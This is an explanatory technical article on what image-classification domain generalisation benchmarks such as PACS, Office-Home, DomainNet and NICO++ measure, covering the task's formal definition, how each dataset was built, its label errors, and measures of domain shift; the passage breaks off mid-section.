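# What single-source domain generalisation benchmarks such as PACS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet measure

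## The task and the origin of its benchmarks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose someone trains one on photographs of dogs, horses and guitars until it labels new photographs well, then gives it pencil sketches of the same things. The labels have not changed, and a person could still apply them easily. But a sketch has no colour, no fur texture and usually no background, and the classifier's accuracy may have depended on any of those. Single-source domain generalisation is the problem of training on the photographs alone and still getting good accuracy on sketches, paintings, cartoons and other kinds of image.

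A *domain* is a set of images made or collected in a similar way, such as sketches or photographs taken on grass. Researchers train a classifier on the *source domain* and test it on *target domains* that were not used in training. They measure progress on public image collections already sorted into domains, including PACS (short for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet.

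### The formal task

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label. A domain is a probability distribution $P(x, y)$ over such pairs. The training set is drawn from one source distribution $P_S(x, y)$, and the model is tested on several target distributions $P_{T_1}(x, y), P_{T_2}(x, y), \ldots$, all different from $P_S$. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation with one unknown target. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) treats the targets as draws from an unknown distribution over domains. This is closer to what a user wants, which is accuracy on whatever domain comes next.

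The label set is the same everywhere. If the source has seven classes, so does every target. For a classifier $h$, the accuracy on a target $T$ is

$$A_T(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big(h(x) = y\big),$$

the share of target images that get the right label. The aim is to make $A_T(h)$ high on all the targets, and papers usually report an average over them.

The task is hard because training may not use any image from a target domain, labelled or unlabelled. *PAPT++* (2026), a method paper, applies the same rule to the choice among trained models. It is less clear whether a method may use other information about the targets. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) gives its method the name of each target domain, such as "Art Painting", as a text description. The method uses no target images, but on a strict reading, where the targets are unknown, this is already a different task.

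### Covariate, concept and label shift

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) factors the joint distribution as $P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$ and names a shift between source and target after the factor that changes.

*Covariate shift* is a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of images, while $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between image and label, stays the same. The standard example is going from photographs of dogs to sketches of dogs. The source data contain no sketches, so they give no direct evidence about how to label one. The classifier can succeed only if it happens to learn a feature that identifies dogs in both photographs and sketches.

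*Concept shift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. For example, the source collection might label a picture of a rider on horseback "horse", while the target collection labels the same picture "person". Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark should have a lot of covariate shift and little concept shift. This seems right, because errors from a changed labelling rule lower every method's score, and no method can fix them without information about the target.

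*Label shift* is defined by splitting the distribution the other way, as $P(x, y) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. The class frequencies $P(y)$ change, while the images within each class look as they did before. For example, if the source holds equal numbers of dogs, horses and guitars and the target comes from a riding school, nearly every target image may be a horse that looks much like those in the source. The shift would not affect the accuracy of a classifier that makes no mistakes, but it would considerably reduce the accuracy of one that tends to label any blurry four-legged animal a dog.

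These categories overlap. At the riding school, $P(x)$ also changes because horse pictures are now more common, and $P(y \mid x)$ changes for the blurry animals because "horse" is now the better guess. Real pairs of domains can mix all three.

### Neighbouring problems

Two older problems look similar and use the same datasets. The difference lies in what the classifier may train on.

| Setting | Labelled source domains | Target images in training |
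|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | one or several | yes, without labels |
| Multi-source domain generalisation | several | none |
| Single-source domain generalisation | one | none |

Domain adaptation assumes that the target domain is known and that images from it have already been collected. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) introduced Office-Home with tests of this kind in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Its four domains give twelve ordered pairs of one source and one target, and they trained a separate model for each pair on all the labelled source images and all the unlabelled target images. The single-source version of the test needs only four models, one per source, and each is tested on the three other domains, which were not used in its training.

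Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, provide a fairly clean comparison of accuracy with and without target data, using images of digits rather than objects. They trained on one digit collection and tested on another, for three pairs of collections. Their method averaged 56.0% accuracy with no target images, 79.5% after fine-tuning on seven labelled target images per class (seventy in all), and 80.9% with ten per class. Labelling a few dozen target images is probably the better first step, so single-source generalisation is for cases where nobody can do that.

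In multi-source generalisation, models still train without target data but can use several labelled source domains. The usual test is to train on all but one of a dataset's domains and measure accuracy on the one left out. With several sources, training can compare domains and favour whatever stays constant between photographs, paintings and cartoons, which a single source doesn't allow. A good multi-source score is therefore weak evidence about single-source performance, even on the same images.

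### How a classifier is trained

A neural network for images is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes in an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, which measures how bad the probabilities are. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a dog, its loss on that picture is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

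Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the plain version of this. It looks for the weights $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $N$ source images,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. In practice the computer takes a small batch of images, works out which tiny change to each weight would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats this thousands of times. Nothing in the formula refers to any other domain. If every dog in the source stands on grass, a network that responds to green backgrounds can lower the average just as well as one that responds to the shape of a dog.

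A model's accuracy can fall sharply on images from a new source. Qiao and colleagues used ERM to train a small network on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, and tested it on four other digit collections. Its accuracy was 76.9% on USPS, which is also handwritten and looks similar, but 27.8% on SVHN, which consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Guessing gives about 10%.

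For the object datasets, researchers seldom start from a blank network. They take a *backbone*, the large part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it (its *features*), and add a small classifier that turns the features into labels. The backbone has nearly always had *pretraining*: somebody has already trained it on another, much larger dataset, usually ImageNet, a big labelled collection consisting mostly of photographs. Further training on the source domain, or *fine-tuning*, then adjusts weights that already work fairly well. Venkateswara and colleagues are frank about the reason, which is that adaptation datasets hold too few images to train a deep network from nothing. They reused a network from ImageNet and let its old layers change at a tenth of the speed of the new one. A typical recent choice, in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for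 Single Domain Generalization* (2026), is ResNet-18 for PACS and the larger ResNet-50 for Office-Home, both pretrained on ImageNet. (The "single source" is thus single only from fine-tuning onwards.)

*Augmentation* means altering images while keeping their labels. A blurred or recoloured photograph of a guitar still shows a guitar, so it can be added to the training set without being labelled again. The alteration must leave the label correct, which turning a 6 upside down does not, because it makes a 9. Most methods for single-source generalisation are essentially ways of choosing alterations that resemble the unknown targets.

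### From dataset bias to PACS

The field began with concern about bias in photo datasets. In 2011 Torralba and Efros reported that the popular image datasets of the time differed in subject and composition, and that classifiers trained on one did poorly on the others. Early benchmarks used such differences to define domains. Office, from 2010, has 31 categories of office objects in three domains: product pictures from Amazon, photos from a good camera, and photos from a webcam. VLCS combines four existing photo collections (PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09), using the five classes they share: bird, car, chair, dog and person.

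Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, thought these tests were too easy and badly motivated. Their main evidence that the tests were too easy was a multi-source experiment on VLCS. They took AlexNet, an early deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on all the source domains pooled together. This baseline, which is just ERM, averaged 72.0% on the held-out domains, against 68.6% for the best earlier method designed for domain generalisation. The comparison is not quite even, because the earlier methods used fixed features from a pretrained network while the baseline could adjust the whole network, but a benchmark on which plain fine-tuning beats every specialised method leaves little room to show the benefit of such methods.

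The results on Office are more mixed than the complaint suggests. In 2017, Venkateswara and colleagues ran adaptation experiments with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 98.8% from webcam to good camera, so this change of camera was hardly a shift. Accuracy was only 55.5% from the good camera to Amazon's product pictures, so some photo-to-photo shifts were hard even when the method could use unlabelled target images.

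The objection about motivation was that photographs are plentiful, so if a classifier fails on some kind of photograph, one can collect more of that kind. Sketches and particular styles of painting are scarce, so it makes sense to learn from photographs and apply the result to them. Li and colleagues therefore built PACS, which ranges from photographs to very abstract drawings. By their measure, crossing domains reduced accuracy about twice as much on PACS as on VLCS. PACS was a multi-source benchmark from the start, with models trained on three domains and tested on the fourth.

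### The single-source setting

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement of several sources and gave a different reason for working without target data. Its example is a robot, for which every combination of task, camera and surroundings produces its own target distribution. People find out which of these matter only after deployment, so even if target images may be easy to photograph, nobody knows in advance which ones to take. This is a fairly good answer to the point that photographs are plentiful, and it makes photo-to-photo shifts worth testing again.

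They also set a different goal from average accuracy:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\; D(P,\,P_S)\,\le\,\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(\theta;\, x, y).$$

The objective is to find the weights whose expected loss is smallest on the worst distribution $P$ within distance $\rho$ of the source. The distance $D$ compares the network's features rather than raw pixels, so a grey image and a coloured version of it need not be far apart. Nobody knows how far the real targets are from the source, and hence what $\rho$ should be. Preparing for distant targets can also reduce accuracy on near ones. When Volpi and colleagues trained on MNIST, their method beat ERM on the three datasets that look different from MNIST but did worse than ERM on USPS, which looks similar.

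Two years later Qiao and colleagues pursued the same worst-case goal under the name "single domain generalization" and called the problem important but seldom studied. Both papers tested on digits and computer-generated road scenes, and the second added CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise. Neither used PACS, Office-Home, NICO++ or DomainNet.

Researchers adopted the four object datasets for single-source work, but none was designed for it. PACS and NICO++ were made for domain generalisation in general (NICO++ also for adaptation), and Office-Home was made for adaptation from one domain to another. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected DomainNet for *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* because they thought adaptation research relied too much on a single source. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* now trains on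 DomainNet's photographs alone and tests on the other five domains.

As the benchmarks have been adopted, the tests have also become less closely tied to the reasons for them. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* uses only photographs as the source on PACS, which fits the argument from scarcity. *PAPT++* uses each domain as the source in turn and averages the results, so training only on sketches and testing on photographs counts as much as the reverse. Li and colleagues, however, had called photographs the least useful target because there are plenty of them to train on. Zhang and colleagues object to dividing domains by style, which they consider too simple to cover the shifts that occur in practice. NICO++ therefore uses photographs again, with domains such as grass and water that describe an object's surroundings.

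## How the four datasets were built

Nearly all the images in PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++ came from the web or from older research collections. Each dataset's team chose a list of classes and a list of domains, gathered images for every combination of the two, and kept the ones that fitted. The largest dataset is about sixty times the size of the smallest. The datasets also differ in how carefully people checked the labels and in what counts as a domain.

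| Dataset | Classes | Images | Images in each domain | Origin of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (2017) | 7 | 9,991 | photo 1,670; art painting 2,048; cartoon 2,344; sketch 3,929 | Caltech256, Sketchy, TU-Berlin, Google Images |
| Office-Home (2017) | 65 | 15,588 | art 2,427; clipart 4,365; product 4,439; real-world 4,357 | DeviantArt, Flickr, clipart sites, Amazon |
| DomainNet (2018) | 345 | 596,010 | clipart 49,000; infograph 53,000; painting 76,000; quickdraw 172,500; real 175,000; sketch 70,000 (all rounded except quickdraw) | image search engines; the game Quick, Draw! |
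| NICO++ (2022) | 80 | about 232,400 | grass 25,103; water 23,043; outdoor 19,326; sand 16,883; winter 16,289; dim 14,412; indoor 14,353; rock 12,727; dark 11,419; autumn 10,506; category-specific domains about 68,300 | image search engines |

A single-source classifier trains on only one domain, so it has fewer images to learn from than the dataset totals suggest. The photo domain in PACS has 1,670 images, or about 240 per class. The art domain in Office-Home has 2,427 images in 65 classes, or about 37 per class, including any held out for validation. Even in NICO++, the autumn domain has only about 130 images per class.

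### PACS and the argument from scarcity

Li and colleagues built PACS from the object classes that four sources had in common: Caltech256 (photographs), Sketchy (photographs and sketches), TU-Berlin (sketches) and Google Images (paintings, cartoons and more photographs). The seven shared classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. This method tends to produce short lists because it excludes any class that one of the sources lacks. The domains are also less uniform than their names suggest, because the photographs come from three sources and the sketches from two, and the sources differ in how subjects were chosen and framed.

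The images from the older collections already had labels. Li and colleagues describe how they put together the rest in only a few lines, and mention no separate round of checking. On the project page, they ask anyone reproducing their results to keep the official split into training and validation images. This is sensible because, with a dataset of this size, a different split could easily change the result a little.

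They combined photographs with art because photographs are plentiful, while sketches and particular styles of painting are scarce. They consider this scarcity intrinsic, since there may be too few images in a given style to train a good model, however much effort one spends.

The argument that data is scarce is convincing for historical styles of painting, because no new originals can be produced. It is less convincing for sketches, which are easy to make. PACS itself has more than twice as many sketches as photographs, and by the end of 2018 Peng and colleagues had taken 172,500 drawings from an online game for DomainNet.

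Like any benchmark of this kind, PACS has to use a stand-in for the problem that motivated it. Measuring accuracy reliably takes a decent number of labelled images per class (the art domain of PACS has about 290), and a domain with that many labelled images is not one where training data are impossible to find. The art domain also holds paintings in general, whereas the really scarce case would be one style with a handful of surviving pictures. The compromise is reasonable, but a good score on transfer from photographs to art in PACS is only indirect evidence about rare styles.

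### Office-Home

Venkateswara and colleagues built Office-Home mainly to provide a dataset large enough for deep networks. Office, the usual test for domain adaptation at the time, has only 4,110 images, and a variant called Office-Caltech has 2,533. Both date from before deep learning became popular.

The team that built Office-Home collected images of 65 kinds of everyday object. The art and real-world images came from sites such as DeviantArt, where artists post their work, and Flickr, where people share photographs. The clipart came from several clipart sites, and web crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) gathered the product images from Amazon. The team then filtered the images by hand for quality, size and content. They say the hardest part was finding enough public-domain images in all four domains.

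"Art" in Office-Home covers sketches, paintings and ornaments, so it combines kinds of image that PACS separates. "Product" images show an object without a background, as in a shop's catalogue, and "real-world" images show an object photographed with an ordinary camera. Both domains are mostly photographs and differ most obviously in background, so the shift from product to real-world images is much milder than the shift from product images to art.

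Papers give the size of Office-Home as either 15,500 or 15,588 images. Venkateswara and colleagues wrote "around 15,500", and many later papers repeat that rounded figure. *Adaptiope* (Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, 2021) lists the exact count of 15,588, which matches the sum of the four domain counts in the table. Venkateswara and colleagues also report an average of about 70 images per category. That is a little high, since 15,588 images over 65 classes and four domains average about 60 per class in each domain.

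The images are also unevenly spread across classes. The most common class in each domain has 99 images, while the rarest has 39 in clipart, 38 in product, 23 in real-world and 15 in art. Image sizes range from 18 by 18 pixels for a clipart image to 6,500 by 4,900 for a photograph.

Some of these domains are difficult even without a domain shift. Venkateswara and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from VGG-F, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, and tested it on other images from the same domain. Accuracy was 66.4% on product images, 59.7% on real-world images, 54.0% on clipart and 45.0% on art. These figures are from 2017 and a modern backbone would do far better, but they suggest that art is varied and hard to label, so accuracy on it would be fairly low even for a classifier trained on art. This partly explains low scores on art as a target.

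### DomainNet

A different problem with the older adaptation datasets was that, by 2018, methods had nearly solved them. Peng and colleagues point out that many adaptation methods reached about 90% on Office, and that one of them, Self-Ensembling, reached about 99% on a set of five digit collections and 92% on Syn2Real, which goes from computer-generated images to real ones. So besides several source domains, they wanted more images and more classes, to leave room for improvement.

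The DomainNet team collected images for five of the six domains by typing a class name and a domain name into image search engines, for example "aeroplane painting". These domains were clipart, infograph (information graphics that contain the object), painting, real (photographs) and sketch. The searches returned 1.2 million images, many of which did not match the search. Twenty hired annotators spent about 2,500 hours in total checking them. Two annotators looked at each image, and the team kept it only if both agreed. This left 423,500 images, or about 35%.

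The agreement rule is stricter than any check that Li and colleagues or Venkateswara and colleagues describe. But if both annotators looked at all 1.2 million images, they made 2.4 million judgements in 2,500 hours, an average of less than four seconds each. That is enough time to see that a picture has no aeroplane in it, but perhaps not to notice that a supposed painting is a filtered photograph or that two pictures are nearly identical.

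The sixth domain, quickdraw, comes from the online game Quick, Draw!, in which players draw a named object. The game records each stroke as a series of points, with the time at which the player reached each one. Peng and colleagues joined the points of each stroke with a smooth curve (a B-spline) to get a complete drawing, and took 500 drawings for each class. The label is the word the player was given, however bad the drawing. Some of these drawings must be unrecognisable, and failing to classify those doesn't really show a fault in the classifier.

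Quickdraw adds 172,500 images, for a total of about 596,000. *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the exact number as 596,010. Peng and colleagues print 569,010 in one table, but this disagrees with their other counts and almost certainly has two digits swapped.

The 345 classes fall into 24 groups such as furniture, mammals, tools and vegetables. Some are odd choices for an object dataset, such as line, squiggle, zigzag and hexagon, which make more sense as prompts in a drawing game than as things to photograph. Another is the Mona Lisa. A photograph of it is a photograph of a painting, so the real and painting domains differ little for that class.

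Quickdraw has exactly 500 images for every class, but the other domains are very uneven, as these four classes show.

| Class | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Real | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 88 | 75 | 445 | 500 | 54 | 181 |
| Baseball | 116 | 369 | 122 | 500 | 87 | 48 |
| Nail | 41 | 256 | 838 | 500 | 674 | 23 |
| Square | 163 | 211 | 144 | 500 | 98 | 727 |

DomainNet's real domain has 54 images of apples and 674 of nails, while its painting domain has 445 and 838. Training on the real domain and testing on paintings therefore involves label shift as well as a change of style, and the label shift lowers accuracy for a classifier that has learned to treat apples as rare. Peng and colleagues list the nail among the tools, so 838 paintings is a surprisingly large number. A search for "nail painting" mostly returns painted fingernails, so some of the 838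 may be manicures that the annotators failed to remove. If so, the class has different meanings in the two domains, which is concept shift.

#### The cleaned release and Mini-DomainNet

DomainNet also has a cleaned release. TensorFlow's library of public datasets uses it, and *How to Install Datasets*, the instructions for the domain adaptation and generalisation code library Dassl.pytorch, tells users to download the cleaned lists of training and test images. A copy of DomainNet on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has 409,832 training and 176,743 test images. The total of 586,575 is 9,435 (1.6%) fewer than in the original. This copy is probably the cleaned release, in which case the missing images were presumably a mixture of duplicates and wrongly labelled images.

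Two papers can both report DomainNet accuracy on slightly different images, because one used the original release and the other the cleaned one. The difference is small relative to the accuracies, but old baseline figures from the original release are not strictly comparable with a new method's results on the cleaned release.

Mini-DomainNet is a subset of DomainNet for people without the compute to train on the whole dataset. It keeps four domains (clipart, painting, real and sketch), 126 classes and about 140,000 images, which it shrinks to 96 by 96 pixels. The two missing domains, infograph and quickdraw, are the hardest targets. In a single-source experiment from 2018, Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on each domain in turn, without any adaptation method, and tested it on the other five. Averaged over the sources, accuracy was 15.3% on infograph, 7.4% on quickdraw and at least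 30% on each of the other four. Mini-DomainNet also has fewer classes to confuse. Both differences raise its scores regardless of the method, so they can't be meaningfully compared with DomainNet scores.

### NICO++

Besides objecting to domains defined by style, Zhang and colleagues complained that the older benchmarks have too few domains (four in PACS and Office-Home, six in DomainNet), so researchers usually test each model on only one. They thought a trained model should be tested on several unknown domains at once, as it would encounter in use. NICO++ has enough domains for this, and in their main multi-source experiments they trained on six and tested on four. The dataset also allows a single-source test, with training on one domain and testing on the other nine.

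NICO++ contains photographs of 80 classes: 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 other objects. Ten *common domains* apply to every class. They describe the surroundings (water, grass, sand, rock, indoor, outdoor), the season (autumn, winter) or the light (dim, dark). Each domain covers several related situations, so "water" includes an animal swimming, in a pool or in a river.

The collection procedure for NICO++ resembles that of DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues searched for a class together with a phrase for the domain, such as "dog sitting on grass", and downloaded more than a million images using over 32,000 such combinations. Two annotators labelled the class and domain of each image, and the team kept only the images on which they agreed. This left about 232,400 images, less than a quarter of the total. Checking the domain as well as the class was a good idea, because a search for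 a dog on grass can return a dog on a sofa.

#### Rare combinations and overlapping domains

Photographs of some combinations of class and domain are hard to find. NICO++ has 886 photographs of dogs in water and 861 of cows on grass, but only 50 each of penguins in autumn, indoors and in the dark, according to counts that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. The 800 combinations of a class and a common domain average about 205 images each. Roughly 100 of them have exactly 50, which looks like a minimum at which the collectors stopped.

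As in DomainNet, class frequencies change from one domain to the next. Penguins make up 2.2% of the winter images and 0.5% of the autumn ones. This imbalance partly reflects the world, since penguins appear in snow more often than among fallen leaves. Requiring at least 50 images for every combination of class and domain weakens that link between animal and background, which helps a test meant to separate the two. It probably also makes the pictures in rare combinations stranger than those in common ones.

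The domains in NICO++ also overlap. A photo of a dog on a lawn in October fits grass, autumn and outdoor equally well, but its label records only one of these. A classifier trained on grass has therefore already been trained on many outdoor scenes, whereas the photo and sketch domains in PACS are easy to tell apart. The two annotators can correctly agree that a NICO++ image is outdoor, and it may still look just like the source images.

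#### Category-specific domains

Besides the common domains, each class in NICO++ has ten domains of its own, such as red, on a track and in a gas station for cars, or curved and turned off for monitors. Because these domains differ between classes, none of them can be the source domain for all eighty classes, so a single-source test has to use a common domain. Zhang and colleagues added the class-specific domains for a more flexible multi-source test in which each class has its own training domains.

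Some of these contexts are not really contexts. Three of the ten contexts for flowers are peony, carnation and rose, which are kinds of flower, so going from one to another is more like recognising a new subclass than adapting to new surroundings. One of the ten for camels is "with triple humps", which has 30 images even though no camel has three humps. The images may be edited, show camels standing behind one another, or be mistakes that both annotators missed.

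### Wrong labels, duplicates and ambiguous images

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen examined the datasets that domain adaptation researchers used most, and checked by hand the Amazon domain of Office, the predecessor of Office-Home. They found a laptop labelled "backpack", an extended-warranty icon that the crawler had picked up from a product page, and 71 exact duplicates, about 2.5% of the domain. Many images had only one label but showed a whole desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard, which are all classes in the dataset. Others showed a product in use in a room, although the domain was supposed to have plain backgrounds. They replaced 834 of the 2,817 images, or 30%.

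They also found that some classes changed meaning between domains. "Desk chair" covered only office chairs in the camera domains but a wider range of seats in the Amazon domain, and "bike helmet" included motorcycle helmets only in the Amazon domain. They argue that this is a new class rather than a domain shift. The term for this in these benchmarks is concept shift.

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen say that similar problems occur in Office-Home, though they give no count. Its product images come from the same shop as Office's, and crawlers collected those too. But the 30% figure for Office is probably too high for Office-Home, whose makers filtered the images by hand. The figure also includes correctly labelled images that were ambiguous or had the wrong background, so it isn't an error rate.

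Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *The Office-Home Dataset (cited by 600+ papers) contains hundreds of incorrect labels*, ran a program over Office-Home that flags images whose labels look wrong. It flagged hundreds, many of them computers labelled as laptops or chairs labelled as couches, or the reverse. It also flagged images that fit two classes equally well and images that fit none of the 65. Mauck and Mueller work for the company that sells the program, and their post is partly an advertisement. They give no exact number of wrong labels and no estimate of how often the program is wrong, but their examples are plausible. They quote the dataset makers' documentation, which says the filtering was meant to ensure that the desired object was in the picture, so a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a lamp would pass under either label.

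"Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so between 1.3% and 6% of Office-Home's labels might be wrong. The smaller copy of DomainNet omits 1.6% of the images, which is a rough lower estimate of the share with problems in the original, because cleaning usually removes the obvious cases and misses the subtle ones.

PACS and NICO++ are open to the same kinds of error. Four of the seven PACS classes (person, horse, dog and house) often appear together in paintings, but PACS allows only one label per image. In NICO++, searches for a dog on grass and for a dog outdoors can return the same photograph. If it ended up in both domains, it would be both a training image and a test image. This is worse than a duplicate within one domain because it breaks the rule that target images play no part in training. A repeated image in the target only counts twice in the score, and an image that appears in both the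 training and validation parts of the source inflates source accuracy.

### How the errors compare with reported gains

The errors are about as large as many of the improvements that papers report. On Office-Home, Venkateswara and colleagues' own method averaged 45.5%, 0.6 points above the best earlier method (adaptation, VGG-F pretrained on ImageNet, 2017). On DomainNet, *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* reported 44.3%, 1.7 points above the best earlier result (multi-source adaptation, ResNet-101, 2020). On one split of NICO++, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested beat plain training on the pooled sources by 2.9 points, but it beat the second-best method by less than 0.1 points (multi-source generalisation, ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, 2022). None of these is a single-source result, but they give an idea of how large a difference researchers consider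 worth reporting.

It doesn't follow that label errors explain the gains. Both methods in a comparison face the same wrong labels, so most of the damage cancels. Let $e$ be the share of target images with a wrong label, and let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy against the correct labels, which for simplicity is the same on all images. Let $c$ be the share of the mislabelled images on which the classifier gives exactly the wrong label that the dataset records. The measured accuracy is then

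$$(1-e)\,a + e\,c,$$

and the measured difference between two classifiers is

$$(1-e)(a_1 - a_2) + e\,(c_1 - c_2).$$

Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong and that the first method is truly better by 0.6 points. If the errors are random, $c$ is tiny for both methods. Both then score about 3% below their true scores, so the measured gap is 0.58 points and the ranking is unchanged.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a method can learn them. Suppose the crawlers filed laptops under "computer" in both the source and the target. A method that fits the source closely will repeat this mistake on the target, where the benchmark counts it as correct. If the second method repeats such mistakes 20 percentage points more often than the first, it gains 0.6 points from the second term of the formula, which is enough to cancel the first method's real advantage. The errors that Mauck and Mueller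 show, with computers for laptops and chairs for couches, look systematic in this way.

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen suggest that label errors do more harm in a target domain than in a source domain, because networks tolerate some wrong labels in training, but every wrong label in a test set directly affects the measured accuracy. If each domain in a four-domain dataset takes a turn as the source, it is the source for one model and a target for the other three, so a badly labelled domain affects most of the results.

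Labelling errors can distort results most in the small datasets, where one percentage point of accuracy is about 20 paintings in PACS or 24 pieces of art in Office-Home, compared with more than 500 infographics in DomainNet. But small test sets are also easy to recheck, because only the images on which two methods disagree can affect the gap between them. If two methods disagree on a tenth of the art in Office-Home, one person could check those images, about 240 in total, in an afternoon.

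## Which shifts the domains contain and how large they are

In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, domains differ mainly in how the images were made, while those in NICO++ differ in surroundings, light and season. Several research groups have tried to measure these differences, but their results disagree even about which datasets have the larger shifts. This is mostly because each measure depends on a neural network and the groups used different networks.

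### What changes and what stays the same

A photograph of a dog shows fur, shading, a range of browns and usually a room or lawn in the background. A painting keeps most of this but replaces the fine texture with brushwork. A cartoon dog has flat patches of colour inside dark outlines and often an oversized head. A sketch in PACS keeps little more than the outline and the arrangement of legs, ears and tail. A classifier that recognises dogs by shape is therefore more likely to recognise sketches than one that relies on fur, although cartoons distort shape as well as texture.

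Some of the shifts in DomainNet are more extreme. A quickdraw image may be five or six strokes, and an infographic surrounds the object with text and charts.

In NICO++, a dog keeps its fur and colour while the background changes from a lawn to a beach or a snowfield. But some domains also change how the dog looks. When a dog is swimming, only its head may be visible, and darkness removes colour and detail from both the dog and its surroundings.

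In all four datasets, the domains share a label set, and most images in each domain show one main object, fairly large and near the middle. A person can nearly always recognise the object, except in some quickdraw images. A classifier therefore rarely has to find a small object in a crowded scene, and it never has to notice that an object belongs to none of its classes.

### Divergence and accuracy drop in PACS

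Li and colleagues measured the shifts in PACS in two ways and compared them with those in VLCS, the older collection made up entirely of photographs. Their first measure compares features. They ran the images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, took the features from its seventh layer, and averaged them over each domain. They then applied a softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, so that each average has the form of a probability distribution. Let $P_i$ be the result for source domain $i$ and $Q_j$ the result for target domain $j$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

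$$\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_j) = \sum_k P_i(k)\,\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_j(k)},$$

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. With $n$ source domains and $m$ target domains, the shift is

$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_j),$$

where the weight $\lambda_i$ corrects for unequal numbers of images. PACS came out clearly higher than VLCS.

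This measure is crude because it reduces a whole domain to its average features. Suppose a feature is strongly active in half the images of one domain and absent from the rest, while in another domain it is moderately active in every image. The averages match and the divergence is zero, although the domains are quite different. The measure also treats label shift as a difference in appearance, since two domains drawn in the same style will differ if one has more guitars. Finally, the softmax makes the divergence depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying them all by ten would change it a lot, even though the next layer of the network could undo the change by dividing by ten.

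Their second measure is the drop in accuracy from training within a domain to training on other domains. For $K$ domains it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(A_{k\to k} - A_{\text{others}\to k}\big),$$

where $A_{k\to k}$ is the accuracy on domain $k$ of a network trained on other images from the same domain, and $A_{\text{others}\to k}$ is the accuracy after training on all the remaining domains. The drop was 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS (multi-source, AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, 2017).

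An accuracy drop is more useful than target accuracy alone because it accounts for how hard the images are to classify without a shift. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, the pooled baseline's target accuracy averaged 67.0% on PACS and 72.0% on VLCS, a difference of only five points. If the drop was measured on the same networks, their accuracy within a domain was about 87% on PACS and 82% on VLCS. The VLCS photographs would then be harder to classify even without a shift, which would explain why the two benchmarks differ only about half as much in target accuracy as in accuracy drop.

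The assumption that accuracy within a domain is the best achievable is weak, because the amount of training data also differs. PACS has 2,048 paintings and 7,943 images in its other three domains, so the network trained on those three had almost four times as much data as one trained on paintings. The extra images may offset part of the harm from the shift. In a single-source test, the source could just as easily be the smaller domain, and the drop in accuracy would then partly reflect a shortage of data.

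The average also conceals large differences between domains. The pooled baseline reached 87.7% on photographs, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.1% on sketches. In Li and colleagues' own method, the domains could share most of the first three of AlexNet's eight layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, but little of the last three. The domains could share more of the fifth layer when sketches were left out, so sketches seem to differ most from the other domains.

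A similar drop can be calculated for NICO++, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on images from the target domains. It averaged 89.3%, against 77.4% for ERM on other domains, a drop of 11.9 points (multi-source, ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, 2022). By target domain the drop was:

| Target domain | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Dim | 16.9 |
| Water | 15.2 |
| Outdoor | 11.8 |
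| Rock | 10.2 |
| Autumn | 9.3 |
| Grass | 8.0 |

The two largest drops are for poor light and water, which change how the object itself looks. Changing only the background seems to matter less, although the source domains also varied between these tests.

### Covariate and concept shift in NICO++

Zhang and colleagues wanted separate numbers for covariate shift and concept shift. They measure covariate shift by how differently two classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$ can agree on the source and on the target:

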